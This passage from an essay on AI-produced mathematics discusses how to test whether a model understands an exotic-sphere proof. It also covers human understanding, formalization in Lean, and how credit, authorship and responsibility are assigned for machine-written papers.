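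We can test for understanding from outside by asking why the exotic-sphere proof fails for the standard sphere. It must fail somewhere, because the standard sphere isn't exotic, and a topologist who understood the proof could say which step fails and why. In the lasagna route, for instance, the surfaces made of tori would no longer be independent. The model could have copied this answer from its own paper, so we should also ask about constructions that the papers don't discuss. If it could predict which changes would leave a sphere exotic before doing the full calculation, and give explanations that specialists found correct, it would be doing what we expect of a person who understands, and it would be hard to deny that it understands just because it is a machine.

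Even that wouldn't satisfy Thurston, who wanted people to understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees a practical reason to agree with him. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 October papers could use them for many other things, some of practical value. But he adds that people might happily leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models. If models became better than people at both, the practical reason would disappear. The remaining reason would be that people want to understand mathematics for themselves, which no machine can do for them.

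Morrison's response to the exotic spheres combines the two aims. The day after the papers appeared, Morrison set up a public plan for proving the lasagna route in Lean, invited people to fill in the steps with their own AI systems, and asked experts to correct and improve the plan. The machines would do much of the checking, but the experts would have to divide the argument into parts that make sense to them.

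### Authors, credit and responsibility

Mathematicians and AI companies assign credit for machine proofs very differently. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which more than 4,400 people have signed, takes the strictest position. It states that credit and responsibility belong to humans within the mathematical community, not to automated systems. It adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it.

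OpenAI signs its papers as a company, including all six on exotic spheres, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. A reader commenting on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked on this in May, when Anthropic announced its own disproof of a conjecture that another system had recently refuted. People have also been doing less of the writing. For OpenAI's ten results in August, people worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts. In October, according to Quanta Magazine, the model wrote all 722 papers and a person edited only one.

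Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped write the Leiden Declaration, accepts that its position on authorship doesn't follow logically from what an author is. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, he calls it a political statement. He was answering mathematicians who had refused to sign because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Both sides could agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whom to name as author. A community can choose authorship rules that protect students' careers or discourage careless publishing, but its choice doesn't determine whether a model knows a theorem.

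Credit for the exotic spheres should also go to people who didn't know the result. The lasagna route depends on definitions by Morrison, Walker and Wedrich, and on the homology that Mikhail Khovanov introduced around 2000. A student who works through the whole argument next year may understand it better than any of them, but will deserve no credit for finding it.

Responsibility is different again, because it depends on who can answer for a mistake and correct it. The Leiden Declaration makes human authors responsible for the correctness of any machine-generated argument they publish, and Idrissi refuses to put his name to one if its sounding convincing is his only reason to accept it. OpenAI can correct or withdraw a paper that none of its employees understands, and can suffer if the paper is wrong. Putting Claude's name on a paper doesn't give Anthropic's readers anyone new to hold responsible,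 since the company still decides whether to publish or retract it.
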